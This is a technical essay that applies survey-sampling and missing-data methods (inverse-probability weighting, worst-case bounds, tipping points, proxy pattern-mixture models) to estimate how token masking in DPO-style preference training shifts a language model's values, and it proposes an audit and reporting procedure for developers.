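Hansen and Hurwitz's formula uses the known number of people who didn't reply. We can do the same for tokens by drawing exactly seven of the 70 low-scoring tokens every time. In the floor design, the number drawn varies, and each extra token adds to the estimate even if it is typical. Fixing the number lowers the standard error for value C from 0.135 to about 0.125.

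### Basu's elephants

The statistician Debabrata Basu made up a story in 1971 to show how badly an unbiased estimator can behave. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but has time to weigh only one. The owner plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this isn't a random sample. They agree to choose the elephant by a lottery that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 with probability 1/4,900.

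When the lottery picks Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is Sambo's weight multiplied by 100/99. If Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, the estimate for the whole herd is 4.04 tonnes. If the lottery had picked Jumbo, a 6-tonne elephant, the estimate would have been 29,400 tonnes. The average estimate over all possible draws equals the true total, but no single draw gives a sensible estimate.

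The estimator fails because the selection probabilities are unrelated to the elephants' weights. Random token selection has the same problem if a scoring model gives a tiny probability to a token with a large contribution. With $p = 0.001$, a hedging token would be missing from nearly every update, and its contribution would be multiplied by 1,000 in the rare update that included it. Random prefix cutting creates this risk for the last few tokens of a response, which in a maths problem may contain the final answer.

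One solution is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of units:

$$\hat z_{\text{H}} = \frac{\sum_t M_t z_t / p_t}{\sum_t M_t / p_t}.$$

Statisticians call this the Hájek estimator. With only one elephant in the sample, its inverse-probability weight cancels, so the estimated average is that elephant's body weight. If Sambo is chosen, the estimated total is 200 tonnes, the same figure the owner originally wanted to use.

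The Hájek estimator has a small bias because its denominator is also random. If we apply it separately to each response in the floor design, the average estimate for value C is about 0.104 instead of 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.13. Averaging over many responses reduces the random error but not the bias. Summing the numerators and denominators over the whole batch and dividing once is better, because it makes the bias negligible. When every token has the same probability of being kept, as in the random 20% masks of Li and colleagues, the weights cancel and the denominator becomes the number of kept tokens.

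Another solution is to trim the weights by setting a maximum. Capping the weights in the floor design at 5 instead of 10 halves the standard error for one response to 0.07, but lowers the average estimate from 0.11 to 0.04. The typical total error for a single response still falls, from 0.14 to 0.10. Over 128 responses, however, trimming makes the estimate worse, because the bias of 0.07 remains while the untrimmed estimate has a standard error of only 0.012. Training runs over thousands of steps, so a developer who cares about values should prefer raising the smallest probabilities to trimming the weights.

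### Predicting what the dropped tokens would contribute

Doubly robust estimators combine weights with predictions. Suppose that we have a cheap prediction $\tilde z_t$ of every token's push. The estimate is

$$\hat z_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left[\tilde z_t + \frac{M_t}{p_t}\,(z_t - \tilde z_t)\right].$$

We start from the predictions for all tokens and use the sampled tokens to correct them. If the sampling probabilities are right, the correction cancels any errors in the predictions on average. The result is also correct with wrong probabilities as long as the predictions are right on average, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

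The second safeguard is valuable in medical studies, where researchers usually have to estimate the probabilities. In a token lottery we choose the probabilities, so the benefit is lower variance, because only the prediction errors are multiplied by ten. If the predictions explained three-quarters of the variance of the 70 low-scoring tokens, the standard error for value C would fall from 0.135 to about 0.06.

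Doubly robust estimation doesn't solve the problem of a fixed mask, because a token with $p = 0$ never gets a correction. The estimate relies entirely on the prediction for that token, as it did for small firms in the Statistics Sweden test.

The method is also easier to use for measurement than for training. To estimate the push on caution, we need to predict only one number per token, perhaps from the token's probability and its score, whereas correcting a training update would require predicting a whole gradient, which has one number for every parameter. We could reuse the average gradient of the dropped tokens from an earlier step, but storing it takes as much memory as another copy of the model's parameters, and it goes out of date as the model changes.

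### Weighting in DPO

The proof that inverse-probability weighting is unbiased applies to sums over tokens. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and only the margin $m$ is such a sum. An estimate $\hat m$ from weighted tokens is right on average, but $\log\sigma(\hat m)$ differs on average from $\log\sigma(m)$ because the function $\log\sigma$ is curved. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) analyses this bias for diffusion language models, where training has to estimate the quantity inside the logarithm by sampling.

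The noise also distorts each pair's weight, $\sigma(-m)$. Suppose the true margin is 1, so the weight should be 0.27. If the estimated margin is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the average weight is 0.31. With the same noise around a true margin of −1, the weight should be 0.73 but averages 0.69. Noise therefore pulls the weights towards 0.5, and training concentrates less on the pairs the model gets wrong.

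Errors of this size are plausible. If each response has 70 tokens in the lottery with $p = 0.1$, their log-ratios are typically about 0.3 in size, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then the estimated margin has a standard error of about 1.1. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value Saini and colleagues used, the standard error would be only 0.11 and the bias would hardly matter.

Another problem is that the same draw determines both the pair's weight and the tokens that the weight multiplies. If the draw picks tokens in the chosen response that the model has already learned to favour, the estimated margin is high and the pair's weight is low. A draw of tokens the model hasn't learned yet gets a higher weight. The weight and the term it multiplies are therefore correlated, so the average of their product differs from the product of their averages.

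For an ordinary language model, the solution is simple. The forward pass computes the probability of every token in both responses, so we can calculate the exact margin and sample only for the backward pass. The update for one pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_t \frac{M_t^w}{p_t^w}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w) - \sum_t \frac{M_t^l}{p_t^l}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid x, y_{<t}^l)\right].$$

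The factor in front no longer depends on the lottery. The rest is a weighted sum, so the three-line proof applies and the average update equals that of full-token DPO. In code, the developer computes $\sigma(-m)$ from all tokens, marks it as a constant, and multiplies it by the weighted sum of log-probabilities. The same approach works for SimPO, whose margin also comes from log-probabilities computed in the forward pass.

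The correction makes it harder to save computation because it needs every token's probability under both the model in training and the reference model. Sang and colleagues also found that sampling scattered tokens saved no time on Qwen3-8B. A developer who wants the full-token DPO update may be better off computing it directly. Sampling is more useful when each token takes a lot of computation, as when researchers need separate gradients to find out which tokens affect the model's caution.

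### Weights with a different purpose

TIS-DPO also uses what its name calls importance sampling, and Liu and colleagues also describe their objective as unbiased. But their target isn't the full-token update. They imagine an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward at every position, so that no token matters more than another. Real data differ from this ideal, and the weights are meant to correct for the difference. If $D$ is the distribution of the real data and $r$ a token's reward, the ideal distribution is

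$$D^*(x, y_{<t}, y_t) = \frac{D(x, y_{<t}, y_t)}{k\,e^{\mu r}},$$

where $k$ and $\mu$ are constants for a given context.

A Horvitz–Thompson weight depends on the token's chance of being picked in the lottery, while a TIS-DPO weight depends on the scoring models' estimate of the token's value. In the floor design, the hedge "Probably" would have a weight of 10 in one update out of ten and 0 in the others. This averages to 1, so the design reproduces ordinary training on average. TIS-DPO would give the hedge a weight of 2.0 every time, deliberately doubling its weight in training.

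When tokens are sampled with known probabilities and weighted by the inverse of those probabilities, a bad score makes the update noisier but leaves its average unchanged. TIS-DPO instead computes its weights from estimated rewards, so a bad score changes what the model learns.

We can also combine the two. If a developer decides that token $t$ should count with weight $w_t$, the estimate

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{M_t}{p_t}\, w_t\, z_t$$

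is unbiased for that target. Inverse-probability weighting therefore doesn't depend on full-token training being the right target. Someone who agrees with Saini and colleagues that common words are mostly interference can set $w_t = 0$ for those words and use the lottery for the rest. The choice of values is then explicit in $w_t$ and separate from the choice of which tokens to process.

### Do the weights have a lasting effect?

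There is evidence that importance weights can lose their effect on large neural networks as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected how many images the model classified as dogs early in training, but there was no clear relationship after 1,000 passes through the data. Models trained with different weights made the same predictions about as often as models that differed only in their random starting point.

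A network with enough parameters can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to get one wrong to get another right. The loss never quite reaches zero, and training keeps lowering it by making the model more confident. For simple linear models, theory shows that the boundary between the classes then converges to a position that depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

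Later work has mostly confirmed this and helped explain it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of why the effect fades. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves, for a simplified kind of network, that weighted and unweighted training lead to nearly the same predictions once the training loss is close to zero. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, 2021) attributes the fading to the loss function, not the size of the network. The weights have a lasting effect with losses that fall more slowly than cross-entropy as the model becomes more confident.

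In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early phase of training using a small network and four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without loss re-weighting, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but needed until step 183 to separate the two rare ones. With re-weighting, it had made balanced progress on all the distinctions by step 70. In their mathematical model, both kinds of training reach the same solution, so re-weighting changes only the order in which the network learns.

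Most preference training probably stays in the early phase. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. With extreme weights, the proportions of its answers took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Preference training often makes only a few passes too. In reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new responses, so there is no fixed set of examples to fit perfectly. The weights are more likely to lose their effect in supervised fine-tuning with many passes over a small dataset. Developers could reduce this risk by stopping early or by penalising large parameters. The penalty restored some of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but the strength of the effect then depends on the size of the penalty, which has no connection to the inclusion probabilities.

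Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from the training data had a lasting effect, while weighting them did not. When they removed part of one class, the trained model assigned more images to the other class, and weights meant to correct the imbalance did not. A fixed token mask resembles this removal, whereas a lottery eventually includes every token. Even if the effect of the weights fades over a long training run, the model has still trained directly on tokens that were rarely drawn.

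## What would a sensitivity analysis recommend?

Once a developer has trained a model with a fixed cut-off, reweighting the kept tokens cannot recover what the mask left out. A sensitivity analysis instead calculates how different the dropped tokens would have to be from the kept ones to change a conclusion. The developer can then compute the contributions of some dropped tokens to check whether they are that different.

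In the earlier example, the rule keeps 30% of the tokens, and these push on value C by −0.1 on average, so the masked update weakens C. We want to know whether the full-token update would have weakened it too.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious method comes from the economist Charles Manski and assumes nothing about the missing values except their possible range. Suppose that every value lies between 0 and 1 and that we observe a share $f$ of them, with average $\bar y_{\text{obs}}$. Setting all missing values to 0 gives the lowest possible overall average, and setting them to 1 gives the highest:

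$$f\,\bar y_{\text{obs}} \;\le\; \bar y \;\le\; f\,\bar y_{\text{obs}} + (1-f).$$

The width of this range equals the share of data that is missing, regardless of sample size. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives an example from US election polling. In a May 2024 poll, 54.4% of respondents preferred Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Without assumptions about the rest, the poll shows only that support for Trump was between 0.7% and 99.4%.

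If every token's push on C lies between $-B$ and $B$, the full-token average is within $(1-f)B$ of $f\,\bar z_{\text{kept}}$. With $B = 3$, the average could be anywhere from −2.13 to 2.07, so this bound is almost uninformative.

If a rule keeps a fraction $f$ of the tokens and $f$ is less than half, these bounds can't determine the sign of the overall average, whatever the mean over the kept tokens. Even if every kept token pushed upwards with the full strength $B$, together they would add $fB$ to the average, and the dropped tokens could subtract $(1-f)B$, which is more. ADPO keeps up to 64% of tokens, but even at 64% the kept mean would have to exceed $0.56B$ for the bounds to determine the sign.

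According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 and abandoned them because they were usually too wide. Worst-case bounds also don't work for unbounded quantities. A token's gradient has no fixed maximum, so choosing $B$ is itself an assumption.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the assumption that an outcome never falls as a treatment gets stronger, which can give useful bounds even for a treatment that nobody in the data received. A similar assumption for tokens would be that the average push on C never falls as the score rises. The average push from the dropped tokens would then be at most −0.1, and the full-token update would certainly weaken C.

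We can partly test the assumption on the kept tokens. If the highest-scoring tokens affect C less than those just above the cut-off, the assumption is false.

### The tipping point

A pattern-mixture model gives the observed and missing values separate distributions and combines them according to their shares. For a token mask, we know the kept mean exactly, so the only unknown is the mean $d$ of the dropped tokens. For value C, the full-token average is

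$$0.3 \times (-0.1) + 0.7 \times d.$$

This is positive if $d$ is greater than the tipping point of 0.03/0.7, or about 0.043. If the dropped tokens push on C by more than that on average, the full-token update strengthens C, and the conclusion from the kept tokens is wrong. Across all tokens, the pushes have a standard deviation of 1, so even a slight tendency among the dropped tokens to strengthen C would reverse the conclusion.

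In general, the tipping point is

$$d^* = -\frac{f}{1-f}\,\bar z_{\text{kept}}.$$

With a kept mean of −0.1, it depends on the kept share as follows:

| Kept share | Tipping point for the dropped mean | Distance from the kept mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.043 | 0.143 |
| 0.4 | 0.067 | 0.167 |
| 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

The last column connects the tipping point to what Dominitz and Manski call bounded-variation assumptions, which limit how far the observed and missing means can differ. At a kept share of 0.3, anyone who can defend a limit below 0.143 can conclude that the full-token update weakens C. Dominitz and Manski stress that such a limit needs evidence from the specific case.

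Medical researchers use a version of this method when patients don't return questionnaires. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* (Eriksson, 2026) describes predicting the missing scores from the recorded data, then lowering them by increasing amounts until the conclusion changes (the tipping point). In a simulated registry of 8,000 patients, treatment seemed to improve scores by about 1.2 points out of 100. The benefit disappeared when missing treated patients were assumed to score 7.2 points worse than predicted and missing untreated patients 2.4 points worse. Whether 7.2 points is a lot depends on the smallest difference that matters to patients. Eriksson also reviewed 61 published registry studies, and none reported a tipping point.

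Separate shifts, like those for treated and untreated patients, are also useful in preference training. Dropped tokens in chosen and rejected responses have coefficients of opposite sign, so we have little reason to expect the same average push from both. If half of the dropped tokens come from chosen responses and half from rejected ones, the full-token update strengthens C when the two average pushes add up to more than 0.086. For example, they could be 0.2 for chosen responses and −0.1 for rejected ones.

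The tipping point suits a fixed cut-off better than the other methods based on assumptions alone. It doesn't estimate the dropped mean, so it doesn't need positivity, but it also can't show whether that mean is above or below 0.043.

### Bounds on hidden selection

Other methods assume a limit on how strongly selection can depend on something the analyst hasn't measured. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) traces the idea to a 1959 study of smoking. Some scientists had suggested that a genetic predisposition caused both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers to explain the link, which seemed implausible.

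The statistician Paul Rosenbaum turned this into a general method. It compares two people who look alike in the recorded data and assumes that their odds of treatment differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, compares each person with the average for people who look the same. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) explains that this model lets hidden factors change the odds by at most a factor $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ is 2, one person's odds may be twice the average and another's half of it, which is a fourfold difference. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) gives the general relation, $\Gamma = \Lambda^2$.

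Neither model suits a fixed token mask. The developer knows the rule, so no hidden selection remains after accounting for the scores. The odds of keeping a low-scoring token are zero, and multiplying them by $\Lambda$ still gives zero. Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that every unit has an inclusion probability above zero.

We could ignore the scores and treat every token as having a 30% chance of being kept. The marginal model then assumes that the dropped tokens make the same kinds of contribution as the kept ones, but in different proportions. With the spreads from the earlier example, the pushes of the kept tokens have a standard deviation of about 1.6. If they follow a bell curve, a $\Lambda$ of only 1.12 reaches the tipping point.

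This agrees with the earlier finding that the conclusion about C is fragile, but the underlying assumption is doubtful. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) warns that the marginal model may not be useful when the observed and missing distributions differ too much. ConfPO, for example, drops most of the tokens with tiny gradients, so its kept and dropped tokens differ in kind as well as in proportion.

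### Predicting the missing pushes from a proxy

Proxy pattern-mixture models add information about the missing cases. Rebecca Andridge and Roderick Little proposed them in 2011 for surveys in which some people don't answer. The analyst uses the respondents' data to learn to predict the answer from facts known about everyone, such as age and education. This prediction, called the proxy, is also available for people who didn't answer, so the analyst can check whether the two groups differ on it.

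Yiadom and Andridge (2024), in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, give the estimate for the missing mean. In our notation, with $x$ for the proxy, it is

$$\bar z_{\text{dropped}} = \bar z_{\text{kept}} + \frac{\phi + (1-\phi)\rho_x}{\phi\rho_x + (1-\phi)} \cdot \frac{\text{sd}(z_{\text{kept}})}{\text{sd}(x_{\text{kept}})}\,(\bar x_{\text{dropped}} - \bar x_{\text{kept}}).$$

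Here $\rho_x$ is the correlation between proxy and push among the kept tokens. The parameter $\phi$ runs from 0, where selection depends on the proxy but not the push, to 1, where it depends on the push but not the proxy. No data on the kept tokens can determine $\phi$, so the analyst tries several values. The first fraction equals $\rho_x$ when $\phi$ is 0, 1 when $\phi$ is 0.5, and $1/\rho_x$ when $\phi$ is 1.

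For tokens, we could build the proxy from the score, the probability, the entropy and the position in the response. The forward pass gives us most of these for every dropped token. Suppose that the proxy's mean is 0.18 standard deviations higher among the dropped tokens than among the kept ones. The estimated dropped mean for value C is then:

| Correlation between proxy and push | $\phi = 0$ | $\phi = 0.5$ | $\phi = 1$ |
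| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

With a correlation of 0.5 or more, every estimate is above the tipping point of 0.043, so the full-token update would strengthen C whatever $\phi$ is. With a correlation of 0.2, the sign of the update's effect on C changes at a $\phi$ of about 0.24.

The method has worked on real surveys. In early 2021, two very large US surveys estimated the share of adults who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. One had about 250,000 respondents a week, but by May its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. The other was 14 points too high. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (Andridge, 2023) showed that the model, with a proxy based only on demographic data, could have revealed the direction of the error and given useful bounds on its size.

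West, Little and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples*, extended these measures to relationships between variables in samples of volunteers. They note that without additional data or assumptions, we can't learn from the selected cases how the unselected ones differ. This is a smaller problem for tokens, because we have a lot of information about each dropped token.

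Deciding which values of $\phi$ are realistic is harder. Yiadom and Andridge studied a mental-health score that was missing for 17.7% of survey respondents. Setting $\phi$ to 1 implied that about 75% of people with the worst possible score had left it blank, which they considered extreme. We can't use this kind of check for a token mask, because the chance of keeping a token jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off.

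If the proxy depends only on the score, $\phi$ is 0 and the model extends a straight line below the cut-off. The estimate is wrong if the true relationship bends there. The model also assumes that pushes follow a bell curve in each group, whereas most token gradients are very small and a few are very large. Proxy estimates are therefore best used to decide which values to check first.

### Auditing the dropped tokens

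Dominitz and Manski point out that only assumptions or a new kind of data can solve a missing-data problem. Pollsters might get the new data by following up with people who didn't respond. For tokens, we can get it by computing the contributions of a random sample of dropped tokens, called an audit sample.

Suppose we audit 400 dropped tokens and their pushes on C have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of their mean is $0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.025$. If the true mean is 0.2, it is more than six standard errors above the tipping point, so the audit would almost certainly show that the full-token update strengthens C. If the true mean were 0.05, just above the tipping point, we would need about 20,000 tokens for it to be two standard errors above the tipping point.

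The calculation assumes independent tokens, so each one should ideally come from a different response. If we took 20 tokens from each of 20 responses and tokens in the same response had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise to about 0.043.

Computing a separate gradient for each token would be slow, but we need only its projection on the value direction $u$. We can estimate this by moving the model's parameters a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ along $u$ and measuring how much the token's log-probability changes:

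$$z_t \approx c_t\,\frac{\log \pi_{\theta+\varepsilon u}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\varepsilon}.$$

As before, $c_t$ is the token's coefficient in the update. Two forward passes over a response give the pushes of all its tokens, so an audit of 400 responses can include every dropped token with little extra compute. The step must be small enough for the change to be nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$, but large enough that the change isn't lost to rounding error.

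In DPO, the mask also changes each pair's weight. To estimate the full-token update, we have to compute that weight from the full margin and use it for both kept and dropped tokens.

A small audit can miss rare tokens with large effects. If one dropped token in 1,000 has a very large effect, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none of them, and its standard error will then be misleadingly small. We can reduce this risk by sampling more of the tokens likely to have large gradients, such as improbable ones, and weighting them to correct for the oversampling. If a value appears in only a few responses, such as those warning about mixing two medicines, we should search for those responses and audit them separately.

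### What published sweeps can tell us

Some researchers have already varied their masks and measured the results. These sweeps are partial sensitivity analyses because they show how much a result depends on the share of tokens kept or on the scoring model.

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B with 25 combinations of the shares of tokens kept in chosen and rejected responses. As both shares rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the length-controlled win rate rose from 8.4% to 14.8%. With larger shares, it stayed near 14.7%. The lower-scoring half of the tokens seemed to add very little to the qualities that the judge rewarded.

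Value C could still have changed a lot over the same range while the win rate stayed flat. If its dropped tokens push by 0.2 on average wherever they fall in the ranking, its kept mean would change sign, rising from −0.1 at a share of 0.3 to 0.02 at 0.5 and 0.10 at 0.9.

The experiments in which badly trained oracles made models worse are another sweep of this kind. An oracle trained on 70% of the preference data still brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 13.7%, compared with 14.4% for one trained on all the data. For each data share, Yang and colleagues averaged the results from three random samples. Comparing the tokens that the three oracles selected would also have shown how much the selection depends on chance.

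Saini and colleagues varied how many common vocabulary entries ADPO drops when training Llama-3-8B:

| Vocabulary entries dropped | Length-controlled win rate | Average score from a reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (DPO) | 50.4% | 2.15 |
| About 25 | 48.2% | 1.65 |
| About 50 | 53.1% | 2.20 |
| About 100 | 42.7% | 1.44 |

Two of the three masks did worse than no mask. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that common words are mostly interference, because dropping the 25 most common entries should then have given part of the benefit. Instead it lowered the win rate by 2.3 points, dropping about 25 more raised it by 4.9, and dropping another 50 lowered it by 10.4. Each mask may need its own training settings, or the results may vary more between runs than the reported uncertainties suggest. The advantage over DPO holds at only one of the thresholds tested, so the result needs to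 be replicated before anyone relies on it.

These sweeps measure only general quality. Testing the same models for caution, honesty and deference would show whether those traits also level off, and at what share of tokens kept. The tests would require no further training if the researchers saved the models.

### A procedure for reporting the effect on values

A developer who has already used a fixed mask could proceed as follows.

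1. **Name the values.** The developer chooses them before looking at any results. In a test of 66 values at the usual 5% level, about three would appear to change by chance alone, so a long list needs a stricter threshold.
2. **Estimate a direction for each value.** This takes a set of probe prompts, each with one response that shows the value and one that doesn't. The gradient of the average difference in their log-probabilities gives the direction $u$. The two responses should differ as little as possible otherwise. If the cautious ones are always longer, the direction will partly measure length.
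3. **Check the direction.** A small step along $u$ should raise the value's score on prompts that weren't used to estimate it.
4. **Audit a random sample of dropped tokens.** Contributions change during training, so the audit should cover checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end.
5. **Repeat the analysis with a second scoring model.** It should preferably come from a different model family, since reward models inherit some of their values from the model they started from.
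6. **Report the tipping point next to the audit result.** Readers can then see how close the conclusion came to reversing.

The second scoring model also provides a check on the audit. The full-token average doesn't depend on the mask, so both analyses should give the same figure at the same checkpoint. If that average is 0.11 and the second model's kept tokens push on C by 0.05 on average, its dropped tokens should average about 0.14. A result far from this would point to a mistake in one of the audits.

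Eriksson proposes a minimum set of results for registry studies, including the share of missing data, the estimates with and without correction, and the tipping point. For value C, a similar report might contain:

| Quantity | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Kept share | 0.30 |
| Mean push of kept tokens | −0.10 |
| Tipping point for dropped tokens | 0.043 |
| Mean push of audited tokens (95% interval) | 0.20 (0.15 to 0.25) |
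| Estimated full-token mean (95% interval) | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.14) |

From these figures, the developer would know that the mask had reversed the push on C.

### How reliable are value directions?

The weakest part of this procedure is the value direction. The intervals in the table cover only the error from sampling tokens and would be just as narrow if $u$ measured the wrong thing. Suppose the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the true one. If the true push on C is 0.11 and the push along the rest of the estimated direction is −0.1, the measured push is 0.3 × 0.11 − 0.95 × 0.1, or about −0.06. The audit would report the wrong sign, however many tokens it included.

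The check in step 3 helps, but a step along $u$ can raise the caution score and also change other things. Probe prompts cover only some situations, too. A model may become more cautious about mushrooms and less cautious about medicines, and a single direction for caution would average the two.

A direction is also valid only near the parameters at which we measured it. The AdamW optimiser rescales each parameter's gradient, so the model doesn't move exactly along the sum of the token contributions. We can correct for most of this by applying the same scaling to $u$ before the audit.

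Repeating the audit at several checkpoints shows how the dropped tokens' estimated contributions change during training, but all of those checkpoints come from the masked run. A model trained on every token would have had different parameters after the first few steps, so its tokens would have contributed differently from then on. The audit therefore estimates what the dropped tokens would have added at each checkpoint of the masked run, and adding up these estimates doesn't give the difference between the two finished models.
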